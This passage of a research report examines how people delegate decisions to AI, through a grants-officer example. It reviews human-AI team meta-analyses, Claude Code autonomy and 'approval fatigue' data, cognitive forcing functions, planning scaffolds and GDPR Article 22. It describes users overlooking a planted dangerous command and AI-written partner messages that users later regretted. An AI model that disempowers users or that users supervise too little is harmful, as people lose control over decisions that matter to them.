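| Comparisons with the better of the two alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone.

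In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combining the two led to losses in tasks that involved choosing between options (−0.27) and a gain in tasks that involved creating something (0.19), though that gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

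Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to trust would score about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants fell about 19 points short on the reviews and only 5 points short on the birds. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not measure how well people judged when to trust themselves.

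But an AI that is good at a task does not always improve the decisions of people who use it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same scan.

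The 2026 analysis has some weaknesses. Only 171 of its comparisons included the AI working alone, and the experiments behind them may be unusual. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Comparing the combination with whichever scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher scorer in any one experiment may have been lucky. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular office.

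The more useful finding for the officer may be that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two). This is only an association, but it fits the 2024 data, where in nearly all the experiments a person saw the AI's complete answer and then made the whole decision again.

### Why people hand over the wrong cases

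*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can choose what to delegate. A 2019 working paper by the same researchers, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, describes the design. In the two main studies, 902 participants sorted photographs of everyday objects and animals into ten classes. For each photograph, they could answer themselves or pass it to an image-recognition system without seeing its answer. In another condition, the system went first and passed photographs to people.

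A simple rule that works well here is to answer when you are certain and delegate when you aren't. Delegating a photograph you would have got wrong can't lower the score, however bad the other party is. But the rule requires people to know which photographs they would get wrong.

Fügener and colleagues found that an AI that delegated to people did better than the AI alone, even if the people were poor at the task, but people did not benefit from delegating to the AI. The researchers then taught participants a rule for when to delegate. Participants followed it consistently but improved only slightly, because they were certain about some wrong answers and doubtful about some right ones. They seemed to welcome the AI's help, so distrust doesn't explain the result.

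The system had the advantage of scoring each possible class, and it could use those scores to estimate how likely it was to be right. It is long out of date, but the finding about people doesn't depend on it. It is less clear whether the finding holds for professionals. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own limits, and some in which experts knew their limits less well than novices did. The evidence from the bird classifiers seems to conflict with this, though they weren't asked to delegate.

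Even an officer who knew her own limits could delegate the wrong cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) starts from the observation that people can't see everything that makes a case suitable for delegation, so they sort cases into categories and treat all cases in a category alike. If two rural clinics look the same on paper, the officer will hand over both or neither, even if the assistant would be right about only one.

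The paper shows mathematically that the AI that is best on its own may be a much worse partner than one designed for the cases people hand over. In the earlier example, an assistant that was right on 95% of hard cases and 65% of easy ones would still average 80%. But if the officer gave it only the hard cases, the two together would be right 92.5% of the time instead of 85%.

She also has to judge the AI, and a single chatbot now does many different jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with the same simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task. In each of 30 rounds, they either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

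People's beliefs about the AI carried over from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task rating the AI 10 points more accurate started the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because, in their view, a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at grammar is probably more likely than average to be good at planning a trip. But carrying a belief over causes mistakes if the system is good at one task and poor at the next.

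People also learned slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who treats her starting belief as a number of imagined past cases. For example, if she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, it counts as eight successes and two failures. If she then sees it succeed in five cases out of ten, her new estimate should be

(8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%

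Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would leave them at 72.5% in this example. That is a moderate error over ten cases, but it matters more if a person switches to another task before catching up.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether people delegated. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence also mattered. According to its abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about it, but according to its introduction, confidence made no difference once the researchers took those beliefs into account.

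### Handing over the planning and the checking

A person who delegates badly may notice and adjust. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes people who hand over the noticing too. In ordinary cognitive offloading, someone draws on past experience with a tool, compares her own ability with the tool's, decides what to offload, and learns from the result. In "metacognitive offloading", she skips these steps or leaves them to the AI. An officer who has an AI assistant add up a budget has offloaded arithmetic. If she also asks it how to approach the applications, whether she has missed anything and whether her decisions are sound, she has offloaded planning and self-checking.

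Fan and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A task may seem too hard or too unimportant to think about, or be so new that the person doesn't know what good work looks like. She may ask the AI to assess her draft because she can't judge it herself. She may then mistake polished but shallow output for good work, and after a run of smooth sessions, she may overestimate her own skill at the task.

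This last step would damage delegation in particular, because people who overrate themselves will keep cases they should hand over. Good evidence shows that AI raises people's confidence in answers they give with its help, including wrong ones. It is less certain that AI raises their opinion of what they could do alone. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which people who outsourced memory to AI remembered less and became overconfident. But Fan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with internet access volunteered fewer answers from their own knowledge and were right more often when they did, so having a tool nearby may make some people more cautious about what they know. Fan and colleagues' own paper reviews research and proposes a theory, which they did not test.

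They accept that handing over a whole task, including the planning, can be sensible when the task is minor and the person doesn't need to learn from it. Fügener and colleagues' results suggest a stronger argument for doing so. If a machine is better than a person at deciding which cases each of them should handle, letting the machine decide gives the most accurate results.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, already hand some decisions back to the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

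This arrangement has a drawback that the photographs don't show. An agent has no reason to ask about a problem it has overlooked, so a user who decides only the questions the agent brings to her will never see the mistakes it is confident about. A second opinion would be most useful for those mistakes.

### What experienced users stop checking

In early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next.

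Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Its data on its own staff fit this reading. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The figures are also consistent with people paying less attention. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her only way to stop it, so she may interrupt more often even though she supervises less overall. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

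Experienced users may differ from beginners in other ways. Someone who has run 750 sessions within a few months is an enthusiast who may have wanted more automation from the start, and some people take a while to find the setting. To tell whether experienced users are supervising better or deliberating less, Anthropic would need to know whether they interrupt when the agent is going wrong.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's requests for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains the change by reporting that users were approving 97% of the requests and by describing a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session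 and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so also having a person review every command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. On these figures, handing over the checking of commands is a good choice for a user.

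Anthropic published this test to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they were probably less careful than real users. The comparison also leaves out how often the automated check blocks something harmless. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to explain all of a 75-point gap.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. The difference suggests that people who approve commands without looking still exercise some judgment, although plans may simply need changing more often.

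Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Those who knew more about the subject delegated more. In a typical session, the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise.

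People who delegate heavily to AI often know the subject well. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Claude rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, which may be more common in sessions that go well.

*Atria Dawn* reports a similar division of work among its own researchers. AI often proposed methods and people usually selected them. People made the final choice about goals in 93.4% of cases. When a task ran into difficulty, people most often helped by supplying context or diagnosing the problem, and they took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. These researchers knew their field and could usually tell whether a method had worked. The grants officer may not find out for years whether a clinic was a good choice, so she can't learn what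 to delegate the way they could.

### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults on how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15.0% of their answers and none of it in 16.0%.

| Area | AI should do all of it | AI should do none of it |
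|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25.3% | – |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. People who trusted it one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted it to do more, while those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less.

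After the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors, whether a task affected people's identity or the people they care about made no detectable difference to whether they kept it for themselves. We would expect both to matter if people reserved the choices that depend on their own values. People may not follow the distinction made in the philosophical argument, or they may not have thought that these tasks, which ranged from finding recipes to coping with distress, involved their values very much.

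The researchers conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps oversight or the final say. Some written answers clearly describe this, such as one from a person who wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming them. Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly said that a person should review, approve or choose. Far more (66.2%) described AI as a helper or collaborator, which may imply that a person decides but leaves it unclear who has the final say.

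Participants trusted a team of a person and an AI about as much as a person alone (3.43 and 3.41 out of 5), and more than an AI alone (3.02). The meta-analyses suggest that this ranking often doesn't match accuracy, at least where the AI performs better. Participants may have considered things other than accuracy, such as having someone to complain to. The survey asked about imaginary situations, whereas people at work often delegate whatever is convenient.

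### When people hand over their own values

Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude without anyone reading them. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, or persuade her that jobs matter more than wildlife when she doesn't really think so. Or she might know what she thinks but submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't express it.

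On this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. Losing a skill matters if someone needs that skill to see her situation accurately, judge what she cares about or act on it.

A transcript rarely shows what a person believes or values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

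- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user delegates moral or other value judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion potential: the user outsources decisions or actions that depend on values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making disempowerment more likely. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even so, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,500 conversations in the sample of 1.5 million, and many more people use AI than the sample covers.

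In some of these conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, and the users seemed to send them with few or no changes. Some came back with regrets, including one who wrote of the messages that "it wasn't me".

Communication was also the area where people in the American survey most often wanted AI to do everything. Most messages are presumably routine, and someone who has AI rearrange a meeting is unlikely to regret it. But messaging a landlord and messaging a partner feel like the same kind of task, and a chatbot makes both equally easy to delegate.

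People did not seem to notice the problem at the time. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues see a possible conflict between what people like in the short term and what is good for them, but acknowledge that people may want to defer. Either way, approval is a poor guide to whether someone has delegated wisely.

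In the same ratings data, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal problems, so the increase doesn't show that individual users were becoming more dependent.

### Does the ability to choose decline with use?

None of these studies shows that people become worse at deciding what to delegate as they use AI more. Fügener and colleagues found that people were bad at it, but their experiment gives no reason to think AI was the cause, and people misjudged their own knowledge long before chatbots existed.

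Anthropic's testers checked less carefully as a session went on, but that decline may disappear after a night's sleep. They also could not choose what to hand over, because the study required them to answer every request. The more experienced users of Claude Code chose to hand over more, but the later test suggests that handing over the approval of commands was often a good choice.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring a decline. They asked people how far they let AI decide what information matters and what to conclude. People who let AI do more of their core thinking reported letting it decide these things more, though the link was weaker among those who monitored their own understanding. The researchers asked only once, so they can't tell whether anyone's answer had changed, and they didn't test whether people had handed over the wrong things.

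Relying on AI could plausibly make people worse at judging when to rely on it. The officer has to know something about budgets to tell when the AI is wrong about them, and the trials in which people had AI do their work suggest that she may learn less about budgets. If the people classifying birds did well because they were good at identifying them, a person who loses skill at a task would also get worse at knowing when to trust herself. But she may learn more about the AI, which would help her delegate better.

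Researchers could test which effect is larger by giving people a mix of cases with known answers and letting them keep or hand over each one. They would measure how often people hand over the cases the AI handles better than they do and keep the rest. If people who had used AI for several months scored lower on this than a randomly chosen group who had not, that would be evidence that the ability declines. Counting how often people delegate would not be enough, because they may be right to delegate.

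## Which designs make people think again?

Anthropic's testers could have stopped every dangerous command, but after 50 or more requests for permission, only about one in 20 did. Giving people more to approve evidently doesn't make them think. Other designs ask people to do part of the deciding themselves, early enough to affect the result.

| What the person does | Part of the decision she keeps |
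|---|---|
| States her aims and criteria before seeing the AI's | Settling what matters |
| Commits to a first answer, then sees the AI's | Judging the case |
| Considers alternatives, questions or objections instead of a verdict | Finding options and weighing them |
| Chooses which cases or tasks to hand over | Deciding how to decide |
| Records her reasons when she signs | Being able to justify the result |

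### Wait, ask or answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too quickly. In 2021, *To Trust or to Think* applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

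Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

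There were three forcing designs:

- On demand: people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
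|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people in these groups still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the explanation immediately. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, so people seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

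On average, people were about as willing to use the forcing designs as the ordinary ones (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5, not a significant difference), though they found the forcing designs more complex. The paper is often remembered for finding that people liked the most effective designs least, but that finding rests mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Some of them may have noticed its mistakes, which is a good reason to trust it less.

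The designs also seemed to help people more if they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. The share of wrong suggestions these people accepted fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The two falls are fairly similar, so this is only modest evidence that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. Oddly, it was the people who enjoyed thinking who liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

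### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often show a plan before they carry out a long task. The plan lets a user check whether the system has understood her, but she can also approve a plausible plan without thinking about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help prevent this.

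The study's 214 online participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans. One included an unsuitable step, one left out an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any mistake.

Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and the control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again.

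Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both assumption and "what if" questions did not help further and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably choose the wrong one.

Perhaps a question about assumptions keeps people focused on the plan in front of them, while a "what if" question leads them to imagine a different one. The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right. It also had only one example of each type of mistake, so the result may depend on those particular examples.

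The assistant recommends refusing application 17 because it leaves out staff pay, on the assumption that the clinic needs this grant to pay its staff. If the officer has to name that assumption, she may think to check whether another funder already covers those salaries.

### Setting goals before there is a draft

A metacognitive scaffold is a set of prompts that helps people plan and monitor their thinking. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested one that people used before the AI wrote anything.

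The researchers recruited 297 American workers online. Each wrote two briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a client should introduce hybrid working. For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use the scaffold and the other 144 to use an ordinary chat window beside a document.

People with the scaffold typed their request as usual. They then filled in a panel with their message, their reader, what they wanted the reader to do, their main objective and how much the brief should cover. A second panel offered ways to analyse the question, structures for the brief and critical points to consider. The AI drafted the brief only after these steps. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief, so that the researchers could see whether its effects lasted.

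| | Scaffold for first brief | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load, first brief (out of 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts, second brief (out of 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled topic of first brief after three days | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled topic of second brief after three days | 54% | 38% |

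The scaffold also improved the briefs. An AI judge scored them on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. On average, people with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second. Both differences were small but statistically significant. Human raters scored 107 of the same briefs and found much larger gaps of 0.44 and 0.43 points.

Layout may explain some of this disagreement. The human raters saw the briefs with their original formatting, and those written with the scaffold had more headings, while the AI judge saw plain text. But the human raters' scores for briefs written with and without the scaffold differed most on how feasible the recommendations were, which headings can't easily explain. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

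The experiment did not measure whether people relied too much on the AI, because the researchers did not plant any mistakes for them to catch. The nearest measure is how many people copied the task's wording into the chat instead of writing their own request. On the second brief, 37% of those who had used the scaffold did this, compared with 44% of the others, a difference that may well be due to chance. The results are good evidence that planning first leads to somewhat better briefs, but they provide little evidence on whether people check the AI's work more carefully.

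The AI also generated the choices in both panels. Someone who picks an objective from an AI's list may not have decided what matters, just as the grants officer hadn't when she accepted the assistant's scoring sheet. Encouragingly, people still wrote clearer requests after the panels were removed, so they may have learned to set goals for themselves, at least for the next half hour.

The memory results are less certain. Only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, and the estimates are compatible with anything from a small effect to a very large one. The test was also easy, since people only had to name the topic.

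People with the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful, and felt less in control, than people without it. This may be partly because they had to specify everything at the start, which some said in their comments they disliked. The extra mental load of working with the AI may also have contributed. On the questions about mental load, the clearest increases were in the effort of prompting and managing the AI, keeping track of ideas, and stress. People did not report finding the topic significantly harder to understand, or the arguments significantly harder to develop.

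*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about creative work, distinguishes difficulties that teach a person about the work from those that teach her how to manage the system. Both can be worthwhile, but much of the scaffold's added effort seems to have gone into managing the system. A simpler scaffold might provide most of the benefit with less annoyance, though Kewenig and colleagues did not test one.

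In a study by Xu and colleagues, an AI asked people questions instead of producing work for them to review. People spent more time generating and revising ideas, and felt more confident in the process. Compared with people who had no AI, they reflected more on the underlying problem and proposed more practical solutions. These results are promising, but confidence in a process is not evidence that it leads to better decisions.

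### How rarely AI systems invite reflection

Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, reviewed 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and asked how well each supported reflection. The review scores seven qualities:

- people control the pace
- the system's form invites them to pause
- it leaves them room to interpret their own experience
- it helps them question and reframe what they think
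- it supports reflection over time
- it protects idle moments
- it doesn't exploit what people reveal

Each quality gets 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if strong, so a system can score at most 14. Akhtar and a second researcher scored every system independently, then resolved their disagreements, and Akhtar made the final decisions.

The 12 AI systems averaged 3.9, compared with 5.7 for all 134. Only persuasive technology, which tries to change people's behaviour, scored lower, at 3.8. Just two of the AI systems helped people go beyond describing their thoughts to questioning them. One was a journal that held a conversation with its user. The other, by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, turned explanations into questions. They reported in 2023 that this helped people judge arguments better than ordinary explanations did.

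None of the 12 had a form that invited people to pause, but the scoring rules partly guarantee this result, because a chat interface gets 0 unless its designers have changed its form to encourage reflection. Some of the qualities scored also have little to do with good decisions. For example, the grants officer can judge applications well without software that protects her idle moments.

Akhtar writes that AI systems which slow people down usually impose the pause, but does not count how many do. The nearest figure is that the system set the pace in four of the 12. Akhtar cites *To Trust or to Think* as an example of an imposed pause. This fits the paper's 30-second wait but not its on-demand design, where people chose whether and when to see the AI's suggestion.

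Across the review, systems that let people set the pace scored higher on the other qualities. Designers who care about reflection may be more likely to offer this control, so the control itself may not cause reflection. The two researchers also found it hard to agree on who set the pace, giving the same answer for only 62% of systems before they clarified the rules.

The review is a poor guide to how common these features are. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples rather than at random, and picked the AI systems to represent decision-making and writing tools, not tools for reflection. The scores are also based on how papers describe the designs, not on what users experienced. A larger sample that included recent AI tools for reflection might score considerably better.

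### What the extra effort costs

The scaffold added about 11 minutes to the first brief. If the officer spent that much extra time on each of 40 applications, she would lose most of a working day. But she only needs to set the fund's goals once, so questions about goals take little of her time. Questions about each application take more, and their value depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, and a forcing function raises the share of those cases that people get right by d. The number of cases that people must work through for each extra right answer is

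1 / (w × d)

In the meals experiment, w was 0.25 and d was about 0.19, so people gained one right answer for every 21 questions. At 30 seconds per question, that is about ten minutes of waiting. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, gaining one right answer would take 263 questions and more than two hours. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the good advice that people reject.

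For this reason, *To Trust or to Think* suggests using the strictest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Those cases are hard to find because a system can't flag a mistake it hasn't detected. Checking a few cases at random would catch some of these mistakes.

People can also start clicking through prompts out of habit. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study answered questions about five plans, and people probably think more about a new question than about one they have seen 500 times. Akhtar cites research on tools for limiting screen time, which found that people often override or abandon friction that a system imposes on them. An officer who has to name an assumption for every application may soon name the same one each time.

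Asking people what they want to delegate also has drawbacks. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learning to program had different amounts of choice over what to do. Those with more choice and information were more engaged and motivated but learned no more, which the experimenters attributed to the burden of the extra decisions. People are also poor judges of which cases to hand over, as the experiment with photographs found. An organisation may do better to settle most of these questions in advance.

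The experiments on forcing functions and scaffolds were all online tasks lasting from about 15 minutes to at most 80, so they cannot show whether people would keep thinking after months of the same prompts, or whether their employers would give them time to. The school trial of a tutoring chatbot with safeguards is closer to everyday use, but pupils practising mathematics are supposed to spend effort on learning, whereas employers usually want the work done.

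### Redesigning the grants officer's workflow

The foundation should first decide what the assistant may do. Borchers and colleagues suggest asking who can initiate, veto or override each decision. Here, the assistant may add up budgets, find facts and apply fixed rules, such as the income limit for applicants. It must not refuse an application for any reason that requires judgment. The officer may overrule it with no more justification than she would give for agreeing with it.

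Before she opens the assistant, she writes a few sentences about what the fund is for, much as the teachers in Pakistan set their own learning objectives.

She then reads six applications picked at random, ranks them and writes down her criteria. If ten of the 40 applicants are new groups, there is about an 85% chance that the six include at least one. She would then have a good chance of noticing early that "track record" shuts new groups out, instead of finding out at the twelfth application.

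She waits until she has listed her own criteria before asking the assistant what is missing from them and what someone might object to. She can accept or reject its suggestions, but she has her own list to compare them with. She sets the weights herself, then asks the assistant whether small changes to them would change who wins.

For each application, the assistant checks the budget and gives the best case for and against funding, citing the pages that support each. It also looks for options that nobody has proposed, such as a joint application from two neighbouring clinics. It does not recommend a verdict yet. The officer reads the application and marks it "fund", "refuse" or "unsure".

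When she has marked all 40, she sees the assistant's verdicts. She rereads the applications where she and the assistant disagree, the ones she was unsure about, and perhaps four others at random. For each disagreement, she names the assumption that most affects the assistant's verdict and checks it. Rereading the random ones gives her some chance of catching mistakes they both made.

She may cling to her first verdicts even when the assistant is right, as some participants in the meals experiment may have done. Marking cases "unsure" should make it easier for her to change her mind. If the foundation later learns how the funded projects turned out, it can tell her how often she was right to overrule the assistant. That feedback will be slow, and it will be incomplete because the foundation will rarely find out what the refused projects would have achieved.

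This workflow takes much longer than uploading the files and asking for a ranking, because she still reads every application. As in the city council experiment, working with AI from the start may be better when time is short. If she has only an afternoon, she could let the assistant sort the applications first and spend her time on those near the cut-off. The foundation should know that she would then be delegating most of the refusals.

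She writes one sentence of reasons for each decision before the assistant drafts any letters. The order matters because the specialists who had to justify their analysis afterwards mostly repeated the AI agent's arguments. The assistant then turns her sentences into letters and checks them against one another. Eight acceptances and 32 refusals make 256 pairs to compare, more than a tired person will check by hand. In one of those pairs, applications 9 and 23, her reasons conflict.

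## What does the law require of the person who signs off?

The redesigned workflow takes the grants officer several days. If she approved the assistant's 40 verdicts in an afternoon instead, she would probably not break any of the main laws on automated decisions, because those laws protect individuals and her applicants are organisations.

Suppose the foundation also awards bursaries to trainee nurses, and she has 100 applications to judge with the assistant's help. A refusal may decide whether someone can afford to qualify, so these laws could apply. Much depends on what they require a person to do between the AI's output and the final decision. A weak rule would require only her signature, while a stronger one would also ensure that she has what she needs to decide, such as a say over the criteria, a view of the options, and time to read the file.

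### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

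In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from getting around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". The guidelines don't count a token gesture as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A court decided a case against Uber on similar grounds. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four drivers who lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

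The EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked for the details behind the score, but SCHUFA withheld them as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) turned on whether SCHUFA's credit score was a "decision" under Article 22. Nobody disputed that a machine had produced the score or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They also feared a gap in protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate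 Across Sectors*. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 even though its score had in practice determined the outcome.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never heard of it.

### Does an AI's recommended verdict count as the decision?

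If the assistant recommends refusing 60 of the 100 trainee nurses and the officer refuses 58 of those 60, the recommendations look like the real decisions under the Court's reasoning.

The comparison with SCHUFA isn't exact, though. The gap arose there because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the foundation both runs the assistant and signs the letters. The foundation is therefore responsible either way, and the dispute would be about whether the officer played more than a token part. The company that built the model is probably not in SCHUFA's position, because SCHUFA sold a score made for judging borrowers, while the foundation wrote its own question for a general-purpose system.

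A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If the officer and the assistant each judge 95% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of cases, even if she never looks at its verdict. To learn how strongly she draws on the assistant, one has to know what she would have decided without it. The MIT Solve experiment allowed this comparison by including decisions made without AI. The foundation could collect similar evidence by hiding the verdict in a random sample of cases. If it doesn't, a court will have little more than a log of approvals.

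The ruling also covers only the verdict that the person signs off on, not how the scoring criteria were set. If the assistant writes the scoring sheet and the officer scores all 100 applicants by hand, those count as 100 human decisions under Article 22, even if she never thought about the weights.

### Is Article 22 about to change?

Article 22 has not changed so far, but a revision is under way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal abandons the article's prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's version would instead have stated when solely automated decisions are allowed.

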